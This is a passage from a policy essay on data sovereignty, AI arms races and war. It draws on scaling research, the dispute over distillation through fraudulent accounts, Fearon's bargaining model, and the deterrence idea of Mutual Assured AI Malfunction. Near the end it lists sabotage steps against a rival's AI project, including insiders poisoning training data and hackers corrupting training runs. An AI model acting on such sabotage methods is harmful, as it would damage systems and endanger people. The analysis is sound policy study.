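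The more important limit is that the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Removing every document about one country's railway signals from a model's training data could leave its loss visibly unchanged, but the model would be unable to answer questions about those signals.

### How much text one country could withhold

Most countries could withhold very little. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) mentions that about 100 million tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian remain after filtering a large collection of web text. That is less than 0.001% of 15 trillion tokens. If Slovenia could recall all of its tokens from every developer, the formula predicts the loss would rise by less than one ten-millionth.

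A region could do only slightly more. Even if all 980 billion tokens used to train Singapore's first SEA-LION models had come from Southeast Asia, and every government there had withheld them, a developer with 15 trillion tokens would have 6.5% less text, and its model's loss would rise by about 0.04%.

The language of a text doesn't reliably show which country it comes from. Spanish text comes from some twenty countries, and people all over the world write in English. But English-speaking countries could clearly withhold far more text than Slovenia could. The largest of them is the United States, whose companies already lead in AI, so the country with the most text to withhold is also one that others fear might dominate. Most of the countries that would like to deny it data have much less to withhold.

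Withholding would also start late, because a new law would affect only text written from now on. If every government withheld all new web text from foreign developers starting tomorrow, a developer that got none of it would still have about three-quarters as much text in ten years as it would have had otherwise, assuming 3% annual growth. By the formula, its model's loss would be 0.2% higher. The greater harm would come from being out of date, because the training data would lack ten years of events, research and software.

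A small language community can make foreign models noticeably worse at its language by withholding text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text among the areas with an acute shortage of data, along with good code, mathematics and medicine. If Slovenia had kept its text to itself, a foreign agency might find it harder to write convincing propaganda in Slovenian or to sort through intercepted messages. But Slovenians would also get worse translations and answers from foreign products. A country with no strong model of its own would be giving up a lot for some protection against these uses of AI.

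### Making do with less text

The formula assumes that a model trains on each token once. Developers can get much more from a limited stock of text than this implies, and their methods have improved a good deal since 2023.

The simplest way to make up for missing data is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff and colleagues trained about 400 models to test this. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens. Further passes helped until about the sixteenth, then the gains faded quickly.

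In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a token's second pass is worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh token in models with 23 million to 361 million parameters. If this held for the model with 400 billion parameters, a developer left with half of its 15 trillion tokens could train on them twice and do about as well as with at least 14 trillion fresh ones. The model's loss would rise by less than 0.001, instead of 0.009. The developer would need no extra parameters or compute, since two passes over half the text use as much compute as one pass over all of it.

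But Chai and Xiong also provide probably the best technical argument for withholding data. When the stock of text is fixed, the best number of training passes over it falls as models get larger. In one series of runs, it fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for a model with 2 billion. Beyond a certain point, extra compute makes the model worse, whether the developer uses it for more passes or more parameters. They estimate that with 500 million tokens, the best model has only 164 million parameters and trains for just over five passes. A small enough stock of text therefore limits how large a useful model can be, even if the developer buys more chips.

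A different training method lets a model learn more from limited data. Kim and colleagues gave their models only 200 million tokens and assumed that compute was unlimited. To stop the models memorising their text, they used a penalty on large parameter values up to 30 times stronger than normal. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that these changes together match the loss of the standard method with 5.17 times less data. Running many models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. They predict that the savings will persist with larger datasets, but this has not been shown for a dataset of 15 trillion tokens, which is 75,000 times larger than theirs.

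Developers can also use AI models to generate training text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. Models trained only on text that another model had rephrased learned no faster than models trained on web text. With larger data budgets, however, models trained on a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than with web text alone. Training only on synthetic textbooks gave clearly worse results in many subjects. Using a model with more than about 8 billion parameters to generate the text did not reliably produce better training data, so developers do not need a leading model for this. They can download models of about that size for free.

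*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a test that is closer to denial. The researchers gave models with up to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text they would ideally have had, and generated new text from it. The new text was worth up to 5.2 times as much as repeating the original. Companies already use synthetic text on a large scale. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens and trained an American model with 400 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*).

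Synthetic text is much better at teaching skills than at supplying missing facts, because rewriting an article does not add facts that the article left out. For *It's All Training* (2026), researchers from the company Pleias and several universities generated almost 80 billion tokens, mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and trained small models only on that text. Their model with about 600 million parameters was trained on a small fraction as much text as Qwen3-0.6B, a Chinese model of similar size, but came within 4.7 percentage points of it on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open questions. It did much worse on tests that reward broad knowledge of the web, which the researchers attribute to their narrow choice of sources.

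The method also depends on data beyond the 58,698 articles. The researchers used existing models to write the questions and answers, and those models had learned from far more text than Wikipedia. A state cut off from the world's data could copy the method only if it already had good models. Most states do, because anyone can download one, but those models learned from data that other countries did not withhold.

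Nearly all of these methods use compute in place of data. Bigger models, averaged models and synthetic text all require extra chips and electricity, and only repeating the same text takes no more compute than training on new text. Withholding data therefore works least well against the states with the most chips, which are also the most likely to dominate. It would work better against a state that was short of chips too, but few governments can withhold chips, and those that can have less need to withhold text.

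### Learning from a rival's model

A developer that cannot get a rival's data can sometimes distil the rival's model instead. Governments have been in dispute over this practice since early 2026.

In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Clubic's *Guerre de l'IA*. OpenAI told members of Congress that DeepSeek was trying to copy its models too. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took up the complaint in a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of using tens of thousands of surrogate accounts to escape detection, according to Eadicicco's *White House accuses China of copying American AI models in ‘industrial-scale’ campaign* (2026). In September the government named six companies,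 adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three, according to AFP's *Washington accuses Chinese AI firms of 'systematic' theft from US rivals* (2026).

China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington told CNN in April that the country's progress came from "its own dedication and effort" and from international cooperation, and objected to "unjustified suppression" of Chinese companies. Beijing also dismissed the September claims (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026) and threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

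Distillation is not illegal in itself. Apple has a contract that allows it to distil Google's Gemini, as Clubic points out, and the American complaint is about fraudulent accounts and evasion. The companies that complain also compete with the ones they accuse, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Their numbers may well be right, but they are counts of exchanges, which are weak evidence of how much the Chinese models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise notes that neither the government's nor Anthropic's disclosures measure how much China's AI industry relies on distillation.

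Still, a small amount of such data could be very useful. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text in the worked example. A developer would have little reason to create thousands of false accounts to get that much ordinary web text. A strong model's answers are more useful because they show a weaker model how to carry out a task step by step, and the developer can choose questions to fill the gaps in its own model.

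Stopping all distillation would be hard. American companies can close suspicious accounts, and Semafor's *US accuses China of AI theft* reports that they share information about attempts. Martindale notes that direct attempts may be simple enough to block, but that developers can also buy conversations from third parties. A company with millions of customers cannot control what they all do with its model's answers.

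Distillation mostly helps developers that are behind. It weakens any attempt by a leading state to keep its advantages to itself, but it does little to help that state replace data that others withhold, because the leader has no better model to copy. People who fear dominance might welcome distillation because it narrows the leader's advantage. But the leader regards it as theft, and the threats from both governments suggest that catching up this way does not calm relations.

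### Data that few others have

Withholding data is most likely to work when the data are at once rare, closely held and hard to imitate. Good code and mathematics are scarce, for example, but computers can check them, so developers can generate more without any government's permission. *It's All Training* took about 3,000 mathematical templates, changed the numbers at random and had software recalculate the answers. Software can't determine in the same way whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, because the answer depends on what happened to the patient, and only the hospital has that record.

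Military recordings, such as a navy's sonar archive, meet all three conditions better than almost anything else. The archive is tiny compared with the data in the worked example, and removing it would make no difference to a language model's loss, but a model needs it to recognise submarines. A rival cannot make up for the missing data through distillation either, because navies do not sell access to their sonar models.

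Even so, a state would have to withhold almost all of its data to limit a rival. In a test with specialised mathematical text, Kim and colleagues got better results from 4 billion tokens with their method than from all 73 billion with the usual one. If the same is true of sonar recordings, which it may not be, a spy who copied one-eighteenth of an archive could give a rival's developers as much as they would have got from the whole archive by ordinary methods.

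Ukraine's battlefield data are probably the best current example. Since 2022 its forces have filmed drone warfare against a large modern army. Developers can use this footage to train a drone to recognise a camouflaged vehicle, or to keep following it when jamming cuts the link to the pilot. An army at peace can film exercises, but not an enemy that is trying to hide and shoot back. Most countries therefore have no good substitute for the footage, so Ukraine controls data that they want.

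Withholding Ukraine's battlefield data limits Russia less than other states, because Russia has filmed the same war from the other side and has its own recordings of Ukrainian vehicles, drones and tactics. Ukraine still has a good reason to guard its footage, since doing so can keep Russia from learning how Ukrainian systems see the battlefield and where they fail. But it cannot leave Russia without data for military AI. States that fight each other both collect data on the fighting, so withholding data is least effective between the states that most need restraining.

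Ukraine also gains more from the footage if it shares some with allies, who can supply money, chips and weapons in return. It could give an ally copies, but then it would depend on the ally to guard them and not pass them on. Or it could let the ally's developers train their models on computers under Ukrainian control, so that the footage never left. But the ally would still take away the trained model, and with it much of what made the footage valuable. The model might also contain some of the footage, since Gupta and colleagues point out that large models memorise parts of their training data, especially unusual items, and can reproduce them later. Ukraine can decide who benefits from its data, and perhaps on what terms, but it cannot help an ally's AI without permanently giving up some of the data or its value.

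None of this restrains military AI. Ukraine guards its footage so that it can build better weapons than Russia's and trade the footage for help from its allies, and each trade gives another army better AI. To slow the development of military AI, Ukraine would have to leave its data unused as well as withhold it, and no state at war has a reason to do that while its enemy trains AI on data of its own.

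## Does AI sovereignty calm rivals or push them to compete?

Most governments that keep data at home and fund their own AI models are at peace, and they usually say they want to stop depending on foreign suppliers. They may well mean it, but their neighbours have to judge these programmes by what they can observe, and they can observe very little of what happens inside a data centre.

### How a defensive programme can start a race

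Suppose two neighbouring countries, A and B, have a border dispute and hardly any AI industry.

1. A's ministers worry that a foreign supplier could cut off the AI that their hospitals and tax office use. They ban the export of certain records, build a data centre and pay a university to train a national model.
2. B's intelligence service notices the building and an order for 20,000 chips, but it can't tell what A is training. The export ban makes this harder, because B's companies no longer handle A's records and hear less about what A does with them.
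3. B's analysts think the model is probably for tax forms. But the same chips could train one that finds weak points in B's electricity grid, and if the analysts are wrong, B will need two or three years to catch up.
4. B builds a slightly larger data centre, to be safe, and gives its army a share of it.
5. A's ministers now see a military AI programme next door, so they let their own army use the national model.

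This is a security dilemma, since neither government wanted a race. If A had built bunkers instead, B would have had much less to fear, because bunkers can't be used to invade another country.

Most of the threat to B in this example comes from A's chips and model. If A had only banned the export of records, B would have learned a little less about A, but A's army would have gained almost nothing, since the records were already in the country. A data law is mainly defensive. Data sovereignty alone is therefore unlikely to start an arms race, but AI sovereignty could, because it adds chips and models.

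### Strong and weak sovereignty

*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025) argues that governments are already moving toward stronger AI sovereignty. Frazier calls a country's AI sovereignty strong if it gets all its data, chips, skilled people and energy at home, and weak if it lets trusted allies control some of them. Many countries had settled for weak sovereignty, using Nvidia's chips or Chinese open models. Frazier expects them to abandon weak sovereignty over time, because any dependence will look more dangerous as AI becomes more important to national power.

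Frazier thinks the pursuit of strong sovereignty leads to an arms race. Governments that treat AI as a matter of national security steer its development towards institutions with security clearances. Chip plants and large data centres also cost so much that state-backed bodies with ties to the armed forces are best placed to build them. Military projects then get more money and attention than medicine or climate research. As more countries do this, they cooperate less, and each ends up facing the hostile rivals it had feared, which Frazier calls a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

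His evidence consists of examples. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen had almost unrestricted access to American chips, most of the world faced caps, and about 25 adversaries could import effectively none. Vice President Vance then called for the United States to design and manufacture AI at home. President Macron used the Paris AI summit in February 2025 to promote the French developer Mistral, and China's government put money into its own developers. Canada began to doubt whether it should buy F-35 fighter jets that would be serviced in the United States.

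These examples show that governments want more control over AI, but not that any government sped up its military AI because a rival had become more sovereign, as an arms race would require. Macron was courting investors, and Canada was worried about an ally. Only the United States and China are clearly rivals, and China's official plans had treated AI as a means of strategic competition since 2017.

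Later events fit Frazier's account only in part. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) recount in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, that the Trump administration revoked the three-tier rule in May 2025. In July it adopted a plan to get allies to build on American AI, and it later offered them complete packages of chips, models and security software. The United States was trying to become more independent while getting other countries to rely more on it. That could alarm them too, but it is different from every country withdrawing behind its own borders.

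Frazier also feared that open models would decline as governments moved research into secure laboratories. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, however, Chinese open models made up 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and American ones 15.8%. One year of downloads can't refute a long-term prediction, but so far China has competed partly by giving models away.

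According to Tanner and colleagues, almost no country can achieve full control over everything AI requires. Three firms make nearly all the specialised memory that AI chips need, and China processes about 90% of the world's rare earths. This weakens Frazier's claim that countries will move from weak to strong sovereignty, but his warning could still hold, because countries can set off a race by trying to gain full control even if they fail.

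### Strengths that are also targets

Frazier describes rivals trying to outbuild each other. *AI Sovereignty*, by researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, adds that rivals may also try to slow each other down. Its model is a diagram of causes and effects at three levels: a cabinet of AI chips, a data centre filled with these cabinets, and a country's total computing power.

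When demand for chips, electricity, datasets or other AI inputs outgrows a country's capacity, the shortage generally prompts investment, and new capacity arrives after a delay. The delay differs by input, so a country can have plenty of chips but not enough electricity to run them.

At first the country struggles only against its own limits. An arms race may begin when its leaders start to compare its AI with an adversary's. From then on, each side can damage the inputs that the other builds up. An attacker might bomb a data centre, hack it, block its supply of chips or stir up local opposition to its use of water. The paper's main real-world example is Iran's deliberate strike on two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026.

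AI sovereignty can therefore replace a country's fear of its suppliers with a fear of attack. A country that rents computing power from data centres in ten countries depends on foreign companies, but no single strike can destroy its supply. If it moves everything to two national sites, it relies less on those companies but is easier to attack. It will probably guard the sites and disclose less about them, which will make them even harder for its neighbours to tell from military facilities.

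The paper also proposes measuring AI sovereignty as the share of a country's total computing power that comes from its own sources. Suppose a country uses ten units, of which two are its own. If it builds eight more and cancels its foreign contracts, its sovereignty rises from 20% to 100%, but it has no more computing power than before. A rival that counts data centres from satellite photographs would see a fivefold expansion. It would have to know about the cancelled contracts to realise that the country was only replacing what it had rented.

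*AI Sovereignty* presents a conceptual model and measures none of these effects. The paper calls the model preliminary and says a computer simulation is planned. It also assumes that AI will become an instrument of national power and lead to strategic competition, so the model can show how sovereign programmes might make that competition worse, but not whether they would cause it.

### The fear of being cut off

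Frazier's critics can reply that relying on foreign AI also frightens governments, as supporters of AI independence argue. In June 2026, governments saw a clear example of the danger.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that this was the first time the government had used such an export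 control against an AI company.

The letter did not give details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the method had found only minor software flaws, and that other public models could find them too. On 30 June the company announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Access returned the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

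The order affected friendly countries, including India, which had joined Anthropic's cyber-defence programme only weeks earlier, according to Das and Aryan (2026) in *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*. The head of an Indian security company told them that firms without Mythos would again need weeks to fix flaws they had hoped to fix in hours. He had some interest in sounding alarmed because he sells security services, but the loss of access was real, and a data law would not have prevented it.

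In the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron asked whether Britain's dependence on American companies had become a critical weakness. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, said Britain wanted to offer "technologies that no one else can do without". Britain could then withhold them if another country cut it off. This is a sensible precaution, but every country that succeeds at it also gains a way to threaten others.

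It is much harder to show that the suspension changed any national AI programme. When the order came, India's government was already seeking a much larger budget for the next phase of its AI programme, and Britain had a Sovereign AI Unit. The reports from June record many calls for more investment but no new spending that a government attributed to the suspension. However, those reports were published while the models were still off, and governments usually take months to change their budgets.

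Some of the proposed responses were modest. Financial Express' *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate* cites experts who thought India would need tens of billions of dollars to match the leading labs' computing power. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, did not want the government to spend that much. The Indian Express' *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order* (2026) reports that he suggested using smaller open models, both Indian and Chinese. If governments take his advice, the fear of being cut off will lead them to adopt a cheap fallback rather than enter an arms race.

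China has reacted far more strongly to being cut off. When the United States restricted its access to chipmaking equipment, the Chinese government invested in supercomputers, supported Huawei's alternatives to Nvidia's chips and looked for ways to train models with less computing power. After the United States tightened its chip controls in 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, and later of rare earths. The United States bought stakes in mining companies and, by early 2026, had announced a $12 billion mineral stockpile. Tanner and colleagues describe these moves as ways to manage weak points in supply, but they also form the best-documented spiral in this debate, in which each side's attempts to make itself safer gave the other a new reason to worry.

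The Chinese case supports both Frazier and his critics. Rivals pushed each other towards self-sufficiency, as he expects, but the push was strongest when one cut off the other's supplies. Governments that want to prevent an arms race should probably worry more about supply restrictions than about laws that keep data within the country.

### What the budgets show

If sovereign AI were already an arms race, it should show up in what governments spend. Tanner and colleagues gave these figures for public programmes in February 2026:

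| Programme | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's SEA-LION | about $52 million | models for Southeast Asian languages |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | up to £500 million | economic growth and national security |
| Brazil's AI plan, to 2028 | about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) | national capacity, including supercomputers |
| China's AI fund | $8.2 billion | investment in start-ups |

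The figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they aren't a ranking of the countries' efforts. But they show that most of these governments can't be trying to dominate AI. Britain's whole fund is a small fraction of the tens of billions that experts thought India would need to catch up. Singapore does not intend SEA-LION to compete with the leading models. Their spending looks like ordinary industrial policy, similar to the support governments have long given aircraft and car makers.

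China's fund is harder to classify because the army could later adapt a start-up's civilian model. China's plans also treat AI as both central to development and a means of competition, and a single figure for start-up funding doesn't show how much serves each purpose.

Spending on military AI would be better evidence, but it is difficult to add up because armed forces buy AI as part of drones, radars and software, and keep some of it secret. Showing an arms race would also require figures for at least two rivals over several years, along with signs that one sped up because of the other. Frazier's examples and the sums in the table do not provide this evidence. They are compatible with a race between the United States and China, but they give no reason to think that Singapore or Brazil has joined it.

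### Managed interdependence

Tanner and colleagues propose a middle course they call managed interdependence, in which a government accepts that it will depend on others and tries to control the terms. It lists its foreign suppliers at each stage, from minerals to finished applications, and finds the weak points where it could realistically get a substitute. It then buys from several suppliers and insists on common technical standards so that it can switch between them.

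India does some of this. Its public digital services run on clouds from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as an Indian company. It buys Nvidia's chips but is trying out others, and an Indian institute hopes to have its own chip ready by 2028. Countries could also pool their strengths. Australia and Canada could supply minerals, the Netherlands chipmaking machines, Taiwan finished chips, and Japan and South Korea memory. Tanner and colleagues cite Airbus as a precedent, though they admit such an alliance would be complicated to build and maintain.

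This approach is much cheaper than full independence, but it has drawbacks. A country that keeps buying from foreign companies helps them grow, which makes it harder for its own companies to catch up. Using several suppliers also costs more than using one. And Tanner and colleagues concede that a contract may not protect a customer when a foreign government intervenes.

The June suspension shows how much the choice of suppliers matters. A bank that had used both Anthropic and OpenAI could have moved much of its work to OpenAI when Fable 5 became unavailable. But the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its newer model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, as Sobhan reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Using two American suppliers offers little protection against US government restrictions, so a careful customer would also keep a downloaded model as a fallback.

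Managed interdependence can make an arms race less likely because suppliers know a good deal about their customers. In the United Arab Emirates, a state-aligned company called G42 owns data centres that Microsoft operates under an agreement between governments. The United States therefore has less reason to fear a secret Emirati programme there. Handing operations to Emirati engineers would give the Emirates control but remove a source of reassurance for the United States. The current arrangement provides that reassurance but leaves the Emirates vulnerable to an American order like the one in June.

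The United States and China are unlikely to accept managed interdependence with each other. Neither would let the other's companies run data centres that its armed forces might need, and both have used their remaining trade ties as leverage. Managed interdependence is easiest between friendly countries, which need it least to avoid an arms race.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, all donate to Brookings and would lose business if countries stopped buying technology from abroad. The Brookings report discloses the donations and states that they did not influence its findings. Its case against full independence is still strong because it rests on how few countries can make the necessary parts.

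### When sovereignty reassures

A sovereign programme is most likely to reassure other states if it is visibly defensive, limited in scope and open to outside scrutiny. Singapore's SEA-LION comes close to meeting these conditions. It serves local languages, its budget is far too small to buy dominance, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute runs joint tests with foreign institutes. A neighbour might still worry about Singapore's armed forces, but SEA-LION gives it little new reason to.

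Defensive purpose is the hardest of the three to prove, because an army can adapt a civilian model. But a government can choose projects that make little sense as preparation for war, such as a backup system for hospitals, and keep its army out of them. Limited scope is easier to check. Other states can estimate the size of a data centre, and a government could publish how many chips it has and which foreign services they replace. These measures would soon stop reassuring other states if AI became efficient enough for a small data centre to do what only a huge one can do now.

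Scrutiny can make up for some of these weaknesses, but it requires a government to give up some control. Frazier proposes agreements in which countries share basic research facilities and harmless datasets, and get access to more advanced technology if they accept more transparency. Monitoring and inspections would back these agreements, which he recognises would weaken strong sovereignty. His easier proposal is for each government to put, say, 5% of its military AI budget into a fund for uses such as medicine. This would not need a treaty, but rivals would probably focus more on the other 95%.

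The United States and China would struggle to meet any of the three conditions. Their AI industries are enormous, their armed forces want the technology, and each restricts what the other can learn. American officials speak of "dominance", which Tanner and colleagues think is unlikely to reassure even allies. Countries like A and B have better prospects. A could tell B how many chips it had bought, let foreign researchers test the national model and bar its army from the data centre by law. B would still not know everything A was training, but it would have less reason to build a larger data centre of its own.

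## Does dividing data among states make war less likely?

Rivals can race for decades without fighting, so war needs a separate explanation. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have saved lives and money by agreeing to it beforehand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments that know this still fail to agree. His answer, now a standard starting point in political science, helps identify the causes of war that national control over data could remove.

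### A deal that both sides prefer

Suppose countries A and B both claim a gas field worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 10. Each can therefore expect 40 from a war (half of 100, minus 10). Both would do better with a split that gives each of them more than 40, so they could settle on anything from 41–59 to 59–41.

In general, if A would win with probability p, and war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as shares of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The range is as wide as the two costs combined, so it exists whenever war costs something, even if one side is much stronger. If A had an 80% chance of winning and war would cost each side 10% of the prize, both would prefer peace with A getting between 70% and 90%. B would have to accept a poor deal, but it would still be better than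 war.

The model assumes that leaders don't seek risk for its own sake and that they can divide whatever is in dispute. Fearon thinks few disputes are indivisible, because states can pay each other or make concessions on something else. Rational governments then fight mainly because they have private information that they can't credibly share, or because they can't trust each other to keep a deal. He accepts that irrational leaders, and leaders who don't suffer the losses themselves, also start wars, but the model does not cover them.

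### Wrong guesses about who would win

Suppose A and B each believe they have a 70% chance of winning. Each expects 60 from a war, and no split of 100 gives both of them 60. Smaller mistakes are less likely to prevent a deal. If each believed its chance was 60%, each would expect 50, and an even split would give both what they expected from a war.

The two governments could compare their evidence, but each has a reason to exaggerate or hide its strength. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they refused to compromise. The Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once, an estimate based partly on Japan's much better intelligence. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake because they would not have believed a boast about the quality of its army, and explaining its plan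 would have helped them defeat it.

AI probably makes this problem worse. A government with an AI system that can break into its rival's air defences can't demonstrate that ability without showing the rival which flaws to fix. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to a possible conflict between AI systems and people. But his point that AI capabilities are notoriously hard to measure applies to states too, as does his suggestion that people should put more effort into measuring them.

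Keeping data at home does not correct such mistakes and may add to them, because rivals then learn less about each other's AI. A government can still help by disclosing what its AI can do, but that would undo some of the secrecy that data laws protect.

### When each side asks its own model

Hung Tran, who wrote the Policy Center for the New South's brief on fragmented data, thinks that separate national datasets could mislead governments in a different way. His argument runs as follows:

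1. China filters information for political reasons, the EU protects privacy and polices disinformation, and the United States lets most things circulate. Their bodies of data will grow apart.
2. Datasets that governments have approved will become "ideological data silos". Developers can clean up errors in data, but they can't remove differences that governments put there on purpose.
3. Models trained only on such data will repeat each country's prejudices about the others.
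4. As officials and citizens come to rely on these models, they will trust other countries less and cooperate less.
5. Armed forces are starting to use AI in command. If people don't supervise it closely, a biased model could lead them into an escalation that nobody intended.

Fearon's model shows how dividing data among states could make war more likely. Suppose the general staffs of states A and B each use an AI model trained on their own state's account of its army to estimate their chance of winning. Both may get an estimate of 70%. There would then be no deal that both states preferred to war, even though neither government was lying.

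Tran presents this as a conceptual argument and reports no test of any model. Researchers could run a fairly simple test by describing the same naval collision to American and Chinese models, in both languages, and comparing their answers on who was to blame and what to do next. To isolate the effect of data, they would also need models that differed in little else. As Tran mentions, China requires generative AI to respect "core socialist values", so a Chinese model may avoid a subject because of rules about its answers, even if its training data covered the subject fully.

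The datasets are also much less separate than the argument requires, because developers everywhere share the public web and can distil each other's models. Governments can also consult each other's models. For example, officials in Washington can download a Chinese open model and ask it to assess a dispute, which might teach them something about Beijing's position. The danger is greatest if armies train models on their own secret assessments and nobody outside can challenge the results. Armies relied on human analysts in the same unchecked way long before AI, but a model could spread an error through a whole command at once.

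### Fighting now to avoid a worse peace

Even governments that agree about who would win can go to war if one of them is about to become much stronger. Suppose the gas field yields 100 this year and 100 next year, and the winner of a war takes whatever is left. A is building military AI that will raise its chance of winning from 30% now to 90% next year.

If B fights now, it can expect 70% of 200, minus the cost of 10, or 130. If it waits, A can offer it at most the whole 100 this year. Next year A would have no reason to offer B anything, because a 10% chance of winning 100 would only cover B's cost of fighting. B therefore attacks, since 130 is more than 100.

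Both sides would have preferred a deal to war. If A gave B all of this year's gas and 40 next year, B would have 140 instead of 130, and A would have 60 instead of the 50 it could expect from a war. But nobody can make A hand over the 40 once it is strong. Fearon stresses that the weakening state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an invasion.

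The danger of war depends heavily on how fast A's chance rises. If it rose only from 30% to 50%, B could count on at least 40 next year and would have no reason to fight. In this example, B has a reason to fight once A's chance would rise to about 60% or more. Powell (2006) likewise argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that scholars had explained separately, including wars over territory that affects later bargaining.

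Control over data could prevent this kind of war by slowing A down. For most AI, it would not slow A enough, because more chips can make up for missing text. It might work if A's expected advantage depended on data about B, such as records of B's electricity grid. Without those records, A's chance of success next year might be 55% instead of 90%, and B could wait. This is probably the best argument for using data control to prevent war, but it applies only to attacks that need such records.

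Withholding can also cause the fear it is meant to prevent. If B and its allies cut A off from data, chips and models all at once, A may conclude that its position will never be better than it is today. A data law alone is unlikely to have that effect.

Fearon suggests a remedy that requires less control over data. A rising state can avoid an attack by giving its rival some of the sources of its new strength, much as European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too. Data suit this purpose better than land in one respect, because the rising state can give its rival a copy of a dataset or model and keep its own. It also can't take the copy back, so the gift is more reliable than a promise. But the rival needs enough chips to use the copy, and the rising state has to share the kind of asset that data sovereignty is meant to protect.

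History gives this reasoning some support. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia would soon be too strong for them, which made them more willing to risk war. Fearon doubts that this fear alone was enough to cause the war, and thinks such fears generally work together with other causes.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government in B's position could attack only its rival's AI programme, rather than wait or start a full-scale war. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will do this if a rival comes close to building AI that could dominate them or escape the rival's control. They note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They also think the threat of such attacks could be enough to keep the peace, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual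 assured destruction.

A state that wanted to stop a rival's project could move up a ladder of measures:

1. It spies on the developers, for instance through their phones and workplace messages.
2. It sabotages the project in secret. Insiders tamper with the training data or the model, or hackers make the training run go slightly wrong.
3. It openly attacks the data centre's cooling or power supply by computer.
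4. It bombs the data centre or its power stations.
5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

According to the paper, the lower steps are easy enough that bombing would rarely be necessary. Any worried rival could stop a bid for dominance, so no state would have much reason to attempt one. This could work without a long treaty negotiation, as long as the United States, China and others all recognised that they were vulnerable. In the gas-field example, B could use cheap sabotage to keep A's chance next year below 60%, so neither side would need a war.

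*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual threats of this kind would slow both sides down, but objects that they could lead to military escalation. AI may improve surveillance and computer security so much that secret sabotage by hackers and insiders stops working. A rival could then threaten a project only with missiles, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion, that such a standoff is stable only if each side can both see enough of the other's work and sabotage it.

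Strong AI sovereignty weakens both of these conditions. If a state trains its models at home, with vetted staff and data that never leave guarded sites, its rivals will find it harder to spy on the project or insert false data into it. The state may want only to prevent theft, but it also removes the easy, covert ways of stopping the project and leaves the ones that kill people. A rival that can't see inside the project is also more likely to mistake a harmless one for a threat and attack it.

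Another weakness of secret sabotage as a deterrent is that developers may mistake it for a software fault, fix it and carry on. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it helps saboteurs that training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, because those failures provide cover. But sabotage deters only if the other side knows it happened, and the attacker then loses the benefit of secrecy.

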